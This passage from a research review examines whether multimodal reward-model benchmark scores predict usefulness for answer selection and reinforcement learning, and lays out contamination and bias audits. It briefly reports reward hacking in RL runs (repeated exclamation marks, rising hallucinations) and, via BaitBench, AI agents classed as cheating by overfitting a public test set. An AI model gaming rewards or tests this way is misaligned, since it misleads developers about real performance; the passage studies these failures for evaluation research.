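Reinforcement learning is a harder test, because training keeps changing the policy in whatever direction raises its score. Yang and colleagues used GRPO, an algorithm in which the policy generates a group of answers to each prompt and is trained to favour those that score above the rest. They trained Molmo2-4B as the policy on 50,000 open-ended prompts, with four answers per group.

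Their reward model reads all four answers together before scoring them. For comparison, they trained a conventional model that scores each answer alone. When both learned from the same 73,000 examples, the joint model averaged 64.8% across six benchmarks and the single-answer model 54.0%. The better-scoring design also gave better results in training:

| Test | Before training | Joint reward model | Single-answer reward model |
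|---|---|---|---|
| WildVision (win rate) | 54.6% | 60.2% | 55.8% |
| LLaVA-Bench | 92.4 | 97.0 | 91.6 |
| MMHal (0 to 6) | 3.98 | 4.25 | 4.17 |

The policy performed as well as before on 24 standard image and video tests, so the joint model's gains did not come with losses in other abilities. But part of the gains may come from using closely related models to label the training data and grade the tests. GPT-4V labelled VLFeedback, which was part of the reward model's training data, and GPT-4 graded all three tests in the table.

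The single-answer column shows the most stable of four attempts. Two of the others ended in reward hacking, in which a policy finds answers that score well without being good. Their settings differed from those of the joint model's run:

| Reward model | Weights trained in the policy | Learning rate | Penalty for drifting from the original policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | All but the image encoder | $10^{-5}$ | 0.05 | Steady improvement |
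| Single-answer | Small add-on (rank 32) | $5\times10^{-6}$ | 0.02 | Little improvement |
| Single-answer | Small add-on (rank 64) | $5\times10^{-6}$ | 0.02 | Repeated exclamation marks in reply to everything |
| Single-answer | Full fine-tuning | $5\times10^{-6}$ | 0.02 | Hallucination rate rose from 39.6% to 52.1% |
| Single-answer | Full fine-tuning | $10^{-6}$ | 0.5 | WildVision fell to 53.4% |

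Both failures occurred with a weaker penalty than the joint model had, which leaves the policy freer to exploit errors in the reward model. Yang and colleagues attribute the instability to scoring answers in isolation. That is plausible, but none of the four runs used the joint model's settings, so the table can't establish it.

The experiment also does not show that higher benchmark accuracy caused the better outcome, because the two reward models differ in design as well as in score. Repeating it with reward models built on Qwen3-VL-4B could separate the effects of design and score. With that base model, the single-answer model scored higher on VL-RewardBench (67.4% against 63.6%), Multimodal RewardBench and MM-RLHF-RewardBench, while the joint model did better on best-of-4 tests. If the joint model still trained the better policy, choosing by the three pairwise benchmarks would have meant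 picking the worse reward model for training.

### Two scoring layers with the same score

Most of the multimodal evidence against relying on benchmark scores comes from Li, Fan and colleagues' scoring layers. In one experiment, they used CLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits an image, to rank their altered captions by how much each alteration reduced the fit. They trained one layer on the quarter of pairs with the largest drop and another on the quarter with the smallest. Each layer was trained on 15,000 pairs and added to the same frozen two-billion-parameter model.

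| Test | Trained on edits with the smallest CLIP drop | Trained on edits with the largest CLIP drop | 95% margin on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal RewardBench, five categories | 59.7% | 60.3% | 2.5 points |
| VL-RewardBench, hallucination | 72.0% | 78.4% | 4.4 points |
| VL-RewardBench, reasoning | 63.4% | 56.8% | 7.6 points |

The five categories exclude short visual questions and the safety pairs, where answer length distorts the score. On these categories the layers are indistinguishable, yet they differ by 6.4 points at judging hallucinations. The opposite difference on reasoning could be chance. (The margins treat the two results as independent.)

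In Best-of-N selection, the share of captions with invented objects was 3.8 points lower with the large-drop layer than with a layer on the eight-billion-parameter model, but question-answering accuracy was 2.9 points lower.

Two layers can tie in this way because a benchmark records very little about each. Let $e_k$ be the difference between the representations of the two answers in pair $k$, and $w$ the layer's weights. The score depends only on

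$$\operatorname{sign}(w^\top e_k), \qquad k = 1, \dots, K.$$

Different weights give the same accuracy if they order the same number of pairs correctly, however much they disagree about answers outside the benchmark.

The experiment shows that one benchmark's total can miss a difference that the hallucination category of VL-RewardBench detected. The cause of the difference is less clear than the design suggests. CLIP processes only the first 77 tokens of a text, and the captions average 150 words. In 43% of the pairs, the alteration comes after that point and has no effect on the CLIP score, and the small-drop quarter consists of such pairs. The two layers may therefore differ because one was trained on errors late in a caption, not because its errors were harder to see.

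### When the lower-scoring model selects better

Li, Fan and colleagues also compared layers on 500 hard questions that Claude models had written about photographs. Two versions of Qwen3-VL, with two billion and eight billion parameters, each wrote 16 answers per question. The table shows how often each method selected a correct answer.

| Method of selection | VL-RewardBench accuracy | Answers from the 8B policy | Answers from the 2B policy |
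|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | – | 64.8% | 67.2% |
| Most common answer | – | 66.8% | 73.6% |
| Untrained 2B model | 56.9% | 76.0% | 71.4% |
| Scoring layer on 2B model | 67.9% | 77.6% | 74.2% |
| Scoring layer on 8B model | 68.2% | 74.0% | 76.2% |
| A correct answer among the 16 | – | 88.4% | 94.0% |

On the 8B policy's answers, the 2B layer beats the 8B layer by 3.6 points. Li, Fan and colleagues call this the reverse of their benchmark order. That is true for the five Multimodal RewardBench categories, where the 8B layer leads clearly, but the layers are nearly level on VL-RewardBench. The 2B layer leads across all the released Multimodal RewardBench pairs because of the length effect on the safety pairs.

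The reversal is also small and depends on which policy's answers are used, so neither layer is consistently the better selector. The 3.6-point gap is 18 questions, and the 8B layer leads by ten on the 2B policy's answers.

The untrained model's row shows the results of selecting the answer to which the base model assigns the highest probability. This method scores 11 points below the 2B layer on VL-RewardBench, but only 1.6 points below it on the 8B policy's answers, a difference within the margin of error. Training the layer greatly improved the benchmark score but did not clearly improve selection from that policy's answers.

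Whether a reward model was worth using depended on the policy. The 8B policy tended to repeat its mistakes, and on average 85% of its answers to a question agreed. Its most common answer was therefore often wrong, and all three models in the table did much better than choosing that answer. On MathVista and MMMU, where agreement is a good sign of correctness, choosing the most common answer beat the scoring layer by 1.4 to 3.8 points. A benchmark made of other models' answers doesn't measure how often a particular policy repeats the same wrong answer.

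### A scoring layer trained on the policy's own errors

If selection means telling one policy's good answers from its bad ones, a reward model could be trained on those comparisons. Li, Fan and colleagues built 3,462 pairs from the policies' own answers. For questions with an answer key, they paired a correct answer with a wrong one. For captions, they used CHAIR, an automatic check for mentions of objects that are not in the image, according to the object labels in COCO, a collection of annotated photographs.

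They retrained the 2B scoring layer on these pairs and had it pick one of 16 captions per image. The table averages the results over two policies and two sets of captioning prompts.

| How the caption was chosen | Selector's VL-RewardBench accuracy | Captions with an invented object |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's default caption | – | 37.1% |
| Random choice | – | 39.1% |
| 8B layer trained on altered captions | 68.2% | 39.7% |
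| 2B layer trained on the policy's errors | 61.5% | 32.0% |
| Best caption among the 16 | – | 7.7% |

The retrained layer cut the share of captions with invented objects by 5.1 points (95% interval 3.1 to 7.1) compared with the default caption, while the 8B layer selected captions no better than chance. Yet the retrained layer does worse on VL-RewardBench, where the main 2B and 8B altered-caption layers score 66.9% and 68.2%. Even on the benchmark's hallucination pairs, it was 68.8% accurate, compared with 76.9% for the layer it replaced.

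The 5.1-point figure is probably too high. The training pairs came from the same pools of answers as the test, so the layer had already learned from some of the captions it was selecting. When Li, Fan and colleagues left out all pairs from one set of prompts and tested on that set, the improvement was 4.1 points (interval 1.1 to 6.9), compared with 6.3 points when those pairs were included in training. The difference could come from familiarity with the captions or from the amount of training data, because leaving out one prompt set removed about half of the captioning pairs.

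CHAIR was both the training label and the test. The layer may have learned to prefer captions that mention fewer objects, which would lower the rate of invented objects without making the descriptions more useful. The result shows that the captions mention fewer absent objects, but not that they are more accurate in general. A test that does not use CHAIR would help settle whether they are. Each selection result also comes from a single training run.

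Better selection doesn't require a lower benchmark score. According to the paper's abstract, the retrained layer scored lower on every reward benchmark, but on the reasoning pairs of Multimodal RewardBench 2 it scored slightly higher than its predecessor (53.9% against 53.3%). On the four-billion-parameter model, training the altered-caption layer further on such pairs raised its VL-RewardBench accuracy from 68.0% to 69.0%, while training from scratch gave 61.6%. Without a captioning result for the further-trained layer, it is unclear whether one model can do well at both captioning and the benchmarks.

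A similar experiment with generated images had the same outcome. Qwen-Image generated 12 pictures for each of 160 difficult prompts, and an automatic object detector checked whether they showed the right objects, numbers, colours and positions. A random picture passed 76.5% of the time. Using an 8B layer trained on the detector's verdicts to choose the picture raised this by 5.4 points, with an interval of 0.5 to 10.3. Using the 2B layer trained on altered captions lowered it by 6.5 points. Here too, the training labels and the test came from the same source, in this case the detector.

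### Why selection differs from the benchmark

Benchmark pairs usually consist of answers from different models, or an answer and an altered copy of it. In best-of-N sampling, the reward model compares many answers from one policy. Those answers share a style and often the same mistakes, so the reward model can't use cues that distinguish a strong model from a weak one, or an original from an edited copy.

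For scoring layers trained on altered captions, the mathematics shows what is missing. Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the probability of caption $y$ among real captions for image and prompt $x$, and $\bar q(y \mid x)$ its probability among the altered ones. With no limit on the form of the scoring function, the best score for comparisons across different training examples is

$$s^*(x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{\bar q(y\mid x)} + C,$$

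where $\beta$ is the scaling constant from the loss and $C$ is arbitrary. The score is high when a caption looks like an original and low when it looks like an altered copy. Nothing in the formula measures how many errors the caption contains. This ranks a caption above its altered copy, as a benchmark might require, but 16 captions from a policy are all unaltered, and their errors needn't resemble the planted ones.

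The planted-error test by Li, Fan and colleagues, described in the previous section, supports this. The layers nearly always ranked a caption above its altered copy, but the score difference was only 0.3 to 1.1 times the ordinary spread of scores among the policy's 16 captions, and the selected captions contained no fewer invented objects. A layer can therefore detect a planted error and still give a higher score to another caption that contains a natural error.

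Reinforcement learning raises the same problem. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher* (2025), a theoretical analysis of reward models for text, points out that during training the reward model scores only the current policy's outputs on the training prompts. Accuracy on a benchmark with different prompts and outputs may therefore be misleading.

However, replacing the benchmark's answers with the policy's own does not fully solve the problem. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested this on text-only models in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of reversed labels, then let each in turn stand in for human preferences while the other nine guided a policy. They measured how closely each model's accuracy tracked the quality of the resulting policy. Using the policy's own answers instead of RewardBench's original ones lowered the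 rank correlation from 0.75 to 0.64 for Best-of-N and raised it from 0.61 to 0.65 for reinforcement learning.

The two results are compatible if the reward models varied in a different way in each study. Wen and colleagues' models learned the same kind of comparison with different amounts of noise, so a model that was better on one set of answers was probably better on others. Li, Fan and colleagues changed the kind of comparison, and their layers became better at different things.

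### Range of models, task and answers

Much of the apparent conflict between studies comes from which reward models they compare. In text-only work, *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained ten reward models on between 50,000 and 400,000 preference pairs and used each to train a policy. It then tested how accurately a simple classifier could read qualities such as harmlessness or correctness from each reward model's internal state. For every quality tested, this accuracy correlated above 0.8 with the policy's win rate. With up to eight times as much training data, some of these models should be much better than others, as with the six judges on VL-RewardBench. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) instead compared the top models on RewardBench and found a negative correlation between their scores and the results of training with them.

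Even when benchmark scores span a wide range, reward models with similar scores can lead to different outcomes. Wen and colleagues found correlations between accuracy and outcome of 0.752 for Best-of-N and 0.640 for reinforcement learning, but policies trained with equally accurate reward models varied considerably. If the relationship were linear, accuracy would account for 57% and 41% of the variation in outcomes (the squared correlations). The weaker correlation for reinforcement learning makes sense because Best-of-N can only choose among answers the original policy already gives, while training can move the policy towards answers unlike any in the benchmark.

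How closely the benchmark's task matches the task in use also matters. In the same study, accuracy on maths prompts had a rank correlation of 0.61 with Best-of-N results on maths, while accuracy on chat, code and safety prompts had correlations of 0.24 to 0.34. This fits the multimodal results, in which VL-RewardBench predicted how well models selected answers to exam questions much like its own, but not how well they selected captions. Matching the task did not help in the same way for reinforcement learning. Accuracy on maths had a correlation of 0.15 with results on maths, perhaps because training on one kind of prompt also changes the policy's answers to others.

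Finally, a reward model can suit one policy and not another. Malik and colleagues found that scores on RewardBench 2 correlate strongly with Best-of-N results but are a less reliable guide to reinforcement learning, where results can be much worse if the reward model and the policy come from different base models. A developer who picks the highest-scoring reward model may therefore end up with a worse policy than one who picks a lower-scoring model from the policy's own family.

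## How can one test whether a benchmark measures judgement?

Each test below checks one explanation for a high score other than good judgement. The tests appear roughly in order of increasing effort. The first requires only a search of the training data, while the last two require new annotators or a working policy. A model can pass one test and fail another, so an auditor has to run several.

### Search the training data for benchmark items

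An auditor should search for prompts, images and answers separately, because a shared image reveals much less than a shared pair of answers. The simplest method is to search for identical prompts, ignoring spacing and capital letters. A looser method is to search for shared runs of words, often 13 words long. A 13-word run suits long text problems, but many questions about photographs are shorter than that and so cannot match.

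The image is a better key for these questions. The 256-bit fingerprints that Li, Fan and colleagues compared were difference hashes. A typical difference hash shrinks the image to a grey grid of 17 by 16 pixels and records whether each pixel is brighter than its right-hand neighbour. Resizing or recompressing a photograph changes few of these bits, so a limit of 10 differing bits catches such copies. Cropping or mirroring can change many more, so the limit can miss those copies.

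A third method compares embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024), in *RouteLLM*, used embeddings to audit routers, which decide whether an expensive or a cheap language model should answer a question. They discarded every test question whose cosine similarity to a training question reached 0.95 (identical texts score 1). They also measured how well the training data covered each benchmark as a whole:

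$$S=\frac{c_1+c_2+\dots+c_n}{n},\qquad c_i=\max_j\,\cos(u_i,v_j),$$

where $u_i$ is the embedding of the $i$th of $n$ benchmark prompts, $v_j$ is that of the $j$th training prompt, and $\cos$ is their cosine similarity. The formula finds the closest training prompt for each benchmark prompt and averages the similarities.

An auditor can use this average similarity to detect source overlap that remains after removing duplicates. For MMLU, a text exam, the average was 0.48, and the best router was 5% better than random routing. Ong and colleagues then added about 1,500 questions from MMLU's validation set, less than 2% of the training data. The average rose to 0.57 and the best router's advantage to 21%, even though they had discarded near-identical test questions.

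The average similarity does not show how the matches are distributed. A benchmark with 26% exact copies and a similarity of 0.5 elsewhere averages 0.63, the same as one where every prompt has a similarity of 0.63. The average also tends to rise with the size of the training set, so an auditor should compare samples of equal size. For multimodal data, the embedding has to cover the image as well as the question.

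Loose matching finds more copies but also raises more false alarms. Xin (2026), in *What Should We Remove?*, measured both kinds of error on 16 public collections of maths problems and six maths benchmarks. Two reviewers, who could not see the similarity scores, judged whether each of 594 training problems exposed a benchmark problem. The table gives the results for 146 of these pairs, which Xin had reserved for a final test:

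| Rule for flagging a match | Flagged pairs that were real matches | Real matches found |
|---|---|---|
| Exact or nearly exact text | 100% | 7% |
| Exact or lexical match (mainly shared runs of 13 tokens) | 70% | 30% |
| The same, or cosine similarity of at least 0.95 | 82% | 63% |
| The same, or cosine similarity of at least 0.90 | 67% | 88% |
| The same, or cosine similarity of at least 0.80 | 16% | 99% |
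| Exact match, or a language model's verdict on doubtful pairs | 98% | 98% |

The last rule also uses strict similarity limits for pairs that the language model had not judged. It was clearly the best, and on the other 448 pairs, 95% of its matches were real, compared with only 18% for lexical matching. Maths collections contain many problems that differ only in their numbers, and these share long runs of words without revealing the answer.

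The last column of the table probably overstates how much each rule finds, because Xin could count only matches that at least one search had proposed. The figures also come from maths text and may not hold for photographs. An auditor can estimate how many copies an image search misses by planting known ones. The auditor crops, mirrors or recompresses 100 training images, rewords their questions, and counts how many the search finds. Li, Fan and colleagues do not report such a figure, so their clean subset of VL-RewardBench may still contain some matches.

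Missed matches matter because they stay in the "clean" subset. Suppose 30 of a benchmark's 100 pairs overlap with the training data and a search finds 30% of them. Removing those 9 pairs leaves 91, of which 21, almost a quarter, still overlap with the training data.

A benchmark passes this test if too few of its pairs match the training data to affect a ranking. If 1% of the pairs match, they can add at most one percentage point to a score. But even a perfect search for matches would miss shared labellers, shared answer writers and shared ways of making the worse answer.

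### Compare the overlapping pairs with the clean subset

If the search finds many matches, the next step is to estimate how much they raise the score. This takes two models, one that trained on the source ($T$) and one that did not ($U$). Suppose their accuracies on clean pairs are $k_T$ and $k_U$. The overlapping pairs may be easier or harder, which changes both models' accuracy by $d$, and familiarity adds $f$ for model $T$ only. Then

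$$a_o^T = k_T + d + f,\qquad a_c^T = k_T,\qquad a_o^U = k_U + d,\qquad a_c^U = k_U,$$

where $o$ marks the overlapping pairs and $c$ the clean ones. Subtracting one model's gap from the other's removes both skill and difficulty:

$$f = (a_o^T - a_c^T) - (a_o^U - a_c^U).$$

Statisticians call this a difference-in-differences estimate. If the overlapping pairs make up a share $s$ of the benchmark, familiarity adds $s f$ to the total score. For the invented Judges F and G, $f$ is 29.0 − (−0.1) = 29.1 points. Since 26% of the pairs overlap, familiarity adds 7.6 points to Judge F's score. The estimate of two to five points for RLAIF-V comes from the same calculation.

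The result is noisy because it combines four accuracies. With 326 overlapping and 921 clean pairs, accuracies near 70% and independent errors, the 95% margin of error on $f$ is about eight points. Even on VL-RewardBench, the method can miss a two-point effect on the total score. An auditor who has both models' verdicts on every pair can get a better interval with a paired bootstrap, which resamples the benchmark pairs thousands of times and recalculates $f$ each time.

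A value of $f$ near zero counts as a pass only if the interval is narrow. The method also assumes that the difference in difficulty between the overlapping and clean pairs is the same for both models. This assumption fails if the comparison model trained on something that helps with the clean pairs, so an auditor should use several comparison models, or the same model before training, and make the comparison within one category. If training on the source also raises accuracy on the clean pairs, for example because the same labellers judged them, $f$ will be too low.

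### Train with and without the source

Retraining can measure the effect of a whole data source, including its labelling habits. Researchers can train a separate model on each source, or they can train one model on all the sources and another with one source replaced by the same number of similar pairs from elsewhere. If the replacement lowers the score on the benchmark that shares the source, but not on others, this suggests that the source raised the score.

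Comparing the effects of different data sources requires training sets of equal size. *BaseReward* describes separate models trained on more than ten datasets, but the multimodal ones range from 22,000 pairs to two million. The model trained on the smallest scored 43.2% on VL-RewardBench, and the model trained on the largest scored 78.7%. Because these two datasets differ 90-fold in size, the scores don't show how much of the gap comes from the source. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by matching the number of pairs when they compared four public datasets.

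Text-only preference data is a useful control because it contains none of the benchmark's images. In *BaseReward*, the two best models trained on text alone scored 71.4% on Multimodal RewardBench, higher than any of the five models trained on a single multimodal dataset. On VL-RewardBench, the best model trained on text alone scored 65.6%, 13 points below the best one trained on multimodal data. Multimodal preference data therefore seems to matter much more for VL-RewardBench, but this comparison doesn't show whether the data improves a model's judgement or makes it familiar with the benchmark's material.

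Leaving out a source can also remove a real skill. Retraining takes a lot of compute, especially since each version needs several runs to show how much scores vary by chance. Small scoring layers take little compute to retrain, but they memorise less, so testing with them can understate the risk a source poses to a fully trained model.

### Change the image, the length and the order

The next tests can be run without knowing what was in the training data. Each one changes something that should or should not affect the verdict, then measures how the verdict changes, if at all.

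To test whether a judge uses the image, an auditor can remove it or replace it with an image from another pair. Replacement is better because a missing image is an unusual input that could lower accuracy for other reasons. If accuracy barely falls, the judge is deciding mostly from the text. The reward models that lost only 2.8 points without images could evidently do this. Some pairs can be judged without the image, such as those where one answer is incoherent, so the auditor should first have people mark the pairs that require it. On the marked pairs, accuracy with the wrong image should be close to 50%.

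A stricter version uses two images, such as a red fence and a blue fence, and two captions, each correct for only one image. A judge that ignores the images will choose the same caption both times, so it gets exactly one of the two right, whatever its preferences about wording. Li, Fan and colleagues made such image pairs for training by changing one detail in a prompt and generating both versions from the same random starting point. Their 1,212 pairs took five GPU hours, so a test set would take little computing time. People would still need to check that each image shows what its prompt describes.

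To test for length bias, the auditor first scores two trivial rules, one that always picks the longer answer and one that always picks the shorter. If either scores well above 50%, the benchmark rewards a length preference. The auditor then compares the judge's accuracy on pairs where the chosen answer is longer with its accuracy on pairs where it is shorter. A large gap suggests that the judge is biased towards longer or shorter answers, although one set of pairs may also be harder.

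Controlled rewrites can separate length from difficulty. Liu, Miao and colleagues used both lengthened and shortened versions of answers to identify how a reward model represents length, and treated changes common to all rewrites as a separate effect. An auditor can use the same idea. If $r_0$ is the score of the original, and $r_+$ and $r_-$ are the scores of the longer and shorter versions, then

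$$\text{length effect} = \frac{r_+ - r_-}{2}, \qquad \text{rewriting effect} = \frac{r_+ + r_-}{2} - r_0.$$

If both rewrites lower the score by the same amount, the judge dislikes something about the rewriting and not the length.

Finally, a judge that compares two answers should be tested on every pair in both orders. Let $P_1$ be its accuracy when the chosen answer comes first and $P_2$ its accuracy when the chosen answer comes second. Their average is the judge's overall accuracy, and $P_1 - P_2$ measures its preference for the first position. The auditor should count unreadable verdicts separately, because they lower both $P_1$ and $P_2$ without indicating any preference. Discriminative models that score each answer alone don't need this test.

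These checks find only the shortcuts that the auditor thinks to test for. A judge that matches topics can respond strongly to a changed image without checking individual claims.

### Collect new pairs

An auditor can use new pairs to detect whether a reward model's score depends on the old ones, even without knowing the cause. The new pairs should test the same tasks with new images and questions, answers from models that did not contribute to the training data, and annotators who did not label that data. If the score is lower on the new pairs, there could be several causes, so it helps to change one element at a time, for example by first having new annotators relabel the old pairs.

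The date of a photograph or question can help show whether a model could have seen it in training. Xin included problems from a 2026 maths competition held after most of the 16 collections had been assembled. An image taken after a model's release can't have been in its training data, although a similar one could have been.

In *BaitBench*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) show how far scores can fall on a new test set. They asked AI agents to build prediction models and let the agents score their work repeatedly on a public test set. In one task the labels were coin flips, so no honest method could reliably beat 50%. Solutions that the study's judges classed as cheating lost a median of 25 points on a new test set, while the others lost half a point. The judges could see the new scores, so the difference partly reflects how they classified the solutions, but the experiment illustrates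 a kind of leak that no search for matching examples can find.

Reward model developers can unintentionally create the same leak by choosing among many versions of a model by benchmark score. Li, Fan and colleagues used Multimodal RewardBench to decide which layer of the vision-language model to read, so they did not count their score on it as evidence that their method transfers. The size of the effect depends on how much the versions differ. When Li, Fan and colleagues chose among 540 combinations of training settings, the benchmark score changed by only 0.03 points.

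New pairs may also be harder than the old ones, so the auditor should again compare two models. A model passes if its accuracy falls no more than that of a model never trained on the benchmark's sources. If people agree on fewer of the new pairs, both models' accuracy may fall for that reason alone. The sample must be large enough to compare the two declines reliably. At 80% accuracy, the change in one model's score between 1,247 old pairs and 500 new ones has a 95% margin of error of about four points.

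### Test selection on the policy to be used

A reward model can pass every test described so far and still choose badly among the answers of a particular policy. To test for this, a developer draws perhaps 16 answers from that policy for each of several hundred real prompts, has the reward model choose one per prompt, and has people or an automatic check grade the choices. The check should not be the one that labelled the reward model's training data.

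The result needs controls. One is a random choice among the same answers, and the upper limit is the best answer available. The reward model's share of the possible gain is

$$\frac{\text{selected} - \text{random}}{\text{best} - \text{random}}.$$

When the scoring layer on the two-billion-parameter model chose among the larger policy's answers to hard questions, it achieved (77.6 − 64.8) / (88.4 − 64.8) = 54% of the possible improvement over random choice. The policy's default answer, most common answer and shortest answer are also useful baselines. In that experiment, the larger policy's default answer and a random choice were each right 64.8% of the time, but its shortest answer was right only 44.8% of the time, so a reward model that strongly preferred short answers would have substantially reduced accuracy.

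A reward model passes if it clearly beats simple baselines on prompts like those it will be used for. The test doesn't measure how well the model would work in reinforcement learning.

### Check the numbers

Sampling error alone can explain many differences on a leaderboard. If a model has accuracy $a$ on $n$ independent pairs, the standard error is $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$. At 80% accuracy, the three main benchmarks give:

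| Benchmark | Pairs | Standard error | 95% margin on one score | 95% margin on the difference between two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-RLHF-RewardBench | 170 | 3.1 points | 6.0 points | 8.5 points |
| VL-RewardBench | 1,247 | 1.1 points | 2.2 points | 3.1 points |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 4,711 | 0.6 points | 1.1 points | 1.6 points |

The last column assumes that the two models' errors are unrelated. Models that judge the same pairs often make the same mistakes, and then only the pairs on which they differ matter. If one model alone is right on $b$ pairs and the other alone on $c$, the difference is $(b-c)/n$, with standard error

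$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

With $n = 170$, $b = 10$ and $c = 5$, the difference is 2.9 points and its standard error is 2.3 points. The standard error would be 4.3 points if the models' errors were unrelated. This calculation requires each model's verdict on every pair. Li, Fan and colleagues could not use it to compare their model with GPT-4o because the benchmark papers had published only totals.

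Choosing the best of several versions adds another bias. If ten equally good models had independent errors on MM-RLHF-RewardBench, the highest score would on average be about 1.5 standard errors, or 4.7 points, above their true accuracy.

A reader should also check how authors combine benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues pool the pairs from all three benchmarks, which puts DT2IT-MRM 5.3 points ahead of BaseReward (80.5% against 75.2%). Multimodal RewardBench supplies 77% of those pairs, and the lead falls to 1.9 points if each benchmark counts equally.

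Readers can also recompute totals from category scores. BaseReward's category scores on VL-RewardBench imply a total of 86.1%, but the published total is 82.2%. The scores of two other versions of the model suggest a cause.

The eight category scores and totals fit exactly if BaseReward's developers tested 1,225 pairs: 293 general, 448 hallucination and 484 reasoning. The developers probably sorted the pairs into categories differently and lost 22 of them. These sizes give the main model a total of 82.4%, close to the published figure. If this explanation is right, BaseReward's total is roughly comparable with other models' totals, but its category scores and macro average are not.

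Reported scores in small categories can also be checked, because only certain percentages are possible. MM-RLHF-RewardBench has 42 multiple-choice pairs, judging by other models' scores. *BaseReward* reports a score of 95.74% on them, but 40 correct pairs would be 95.24% and 41 would be 97.62%. This error is harmless, because the nearest possible counts in the five categories add up to 156 of 170, which matches the published total of 91.76%.

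### Models whose training data are unknown

An auditor can't search a closed model's training data or retrain the model without one of its data sources. But changing the images, collecting new pairs and testing selection require only the model's verdicts. New pairs are the most informative of these tests if the auditor keeps them private and compares several models on them.

Other methods try to infer from a model's behaviour whether it was trained on a benchmark. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, tested ten of these methods on text models. They trained a model on half the questions in six benchmarks, which raised its average score to 47.2%, compared with 38.4% after clean training. The best detector then gave a question used in training a higher score than an unused one 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.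 After a short period of reinforcement learning on other questions, the detectors became less accurate, but most of the inflated score remained. When they instead trained an advanced reasoning model on the benchmark as a final step, most detectors performed close to chance. A negative result from such a detector is therefore weak evidence that a model was not trained on the benchmark.

*DCR* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) estimates a model's exposure to a benchmark by questioning the model directly. It checks four levels of exposure, from the general topic to the test questions with their labels, and combines the answers into a risk factor between 0 and 1. It then multiplies the model's accuracy by one minus that factor. On three text benchmarks, the adjusted accuracies were within 4% of the uncontaminated results on average.

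This adjustment doesn't suit preference pairs, because it pulls scores towards zero instead of towards 50%. On a sentiment test with two possible labels, it lowers one model's score from 92.9% to 46.4%, which is less than the expected score from random guessing on balanced labels. Xu and colleagues caution that the adjusted figure is not a model's true accuracy. The questioning may still be useful as a warning sign, particularly if a model can complete a benchmark's questions or recall its labels.

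### An invented audit

Suppose a developer has to choose between two generative judges. On a benchmark of 1,000 pairs, Judge H scores 78% and Judge K scores 75%. H was trained on one of the benchmark's sources, and K was not. The figures in this example are invented.

| Test | Judge H | Judge K |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark pairs found in the training data | 240 | 0 |
| Accuracy on those 240 pairs | 90.0% | 73.8% |
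| Accuracy on the other 760 pairs | 74.2% | 75.4% |
| Score after retraining without the shared source | 73.0% | – |
| Accuracy with an image from another pair | 66% | 56% |
| Accuracy when the chosen answer is longer / shorter | 84% / 68% | 76% / 73% |
| Accuracy when the chosen answer comes first / second | 81% / 75% | 76% / 74% |
| Accuracy on 1,000 new pairs | 70% | 73% |
| Good answers after selection from the developer's policy | 65% | 70% |

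There are enough matches to matter, so the developer calculates the familiarity effect. It is (90.0 − 74.2) − (73.8 − 75.4) = 17.4 points on the overlapping pairs, with a margin of error of eight points. This adds 4.2 points to H's score on the whole benchmark, which is more than its lead over K. Without those 4.2 points, H would score about 73.8%, too close to K's 75% to rank the two.

Retraining gives a similar result. When the developer replaces the shared source with an equal number of pairs from elsewhere, H's score falls by five points on this benchmark and by one point on a second benchmark that doesn't use the source. The four-point difference suggests that the repeated pairs account for most of the effect.

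H also relies more on text than K does. It still picks the chosen answer 66% of the time when given the wrong image. It does much better when the chosen answer is the longer one, which is true of 62% of the pairs. Its preference for the first answer is smaller.

On the new pairs, H loses eight points and K loses two. The six-point difference has a margin of error of 5.4 points, so it is probably not due to chance. With only 500 new pairs, the margin would have been 6.7 points and the result inconclusive.

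In the last test, both judges choose among the policy's answers to 600 prompts. A random choice is good 60% of the time, and at least one good answer exists for 85% of the prompts. K chooses a good answer 70% of the time and H 65%, so K achieves 40% of the possible gain over random choice and H achieves 20%. Only K is right on 75 prompts and only H on 45, which gives K a five-point lead with a margin of error of 3.6 points. The developer should choose K for this policy, despite its lower benchmark score.

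### What to disclose

Much of this work is possible only if benchmark authors publish more than a total score. They should give the source dataset and original identifier of every pair, so that others can find matches and score each source separately. They should also name the model or person that wrote each answer, the origin of each label, and any models used to filter the pairs. Scores for the two length rules and for a judge without images would show how well the text alone predicts the labels. The scoring code should fix the order of the answers and the treatment of ties and unreadable replies. Publishing every tested model's verdicts would allow paired comparisons.

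Model authors should list their training datasets by version and say what any combined collection contains. Li, Fan and colleagues recommend that every paper on a reward model state which pairs it trained on. Authors who say they removed overlapping samples, as Zhang and colleagues do in one sentence, should also report the matching method, its threshold and the number of matches in prompts, images and answers. If a model trained on a benchmark's source, its authors should report its clean-subset score next to the clean-subset score of a model that did not train on that source. They should also say which benchmarks they used to choose between versions, how many versions they tried, and which competing models' scores they measured themselves and which they copied.
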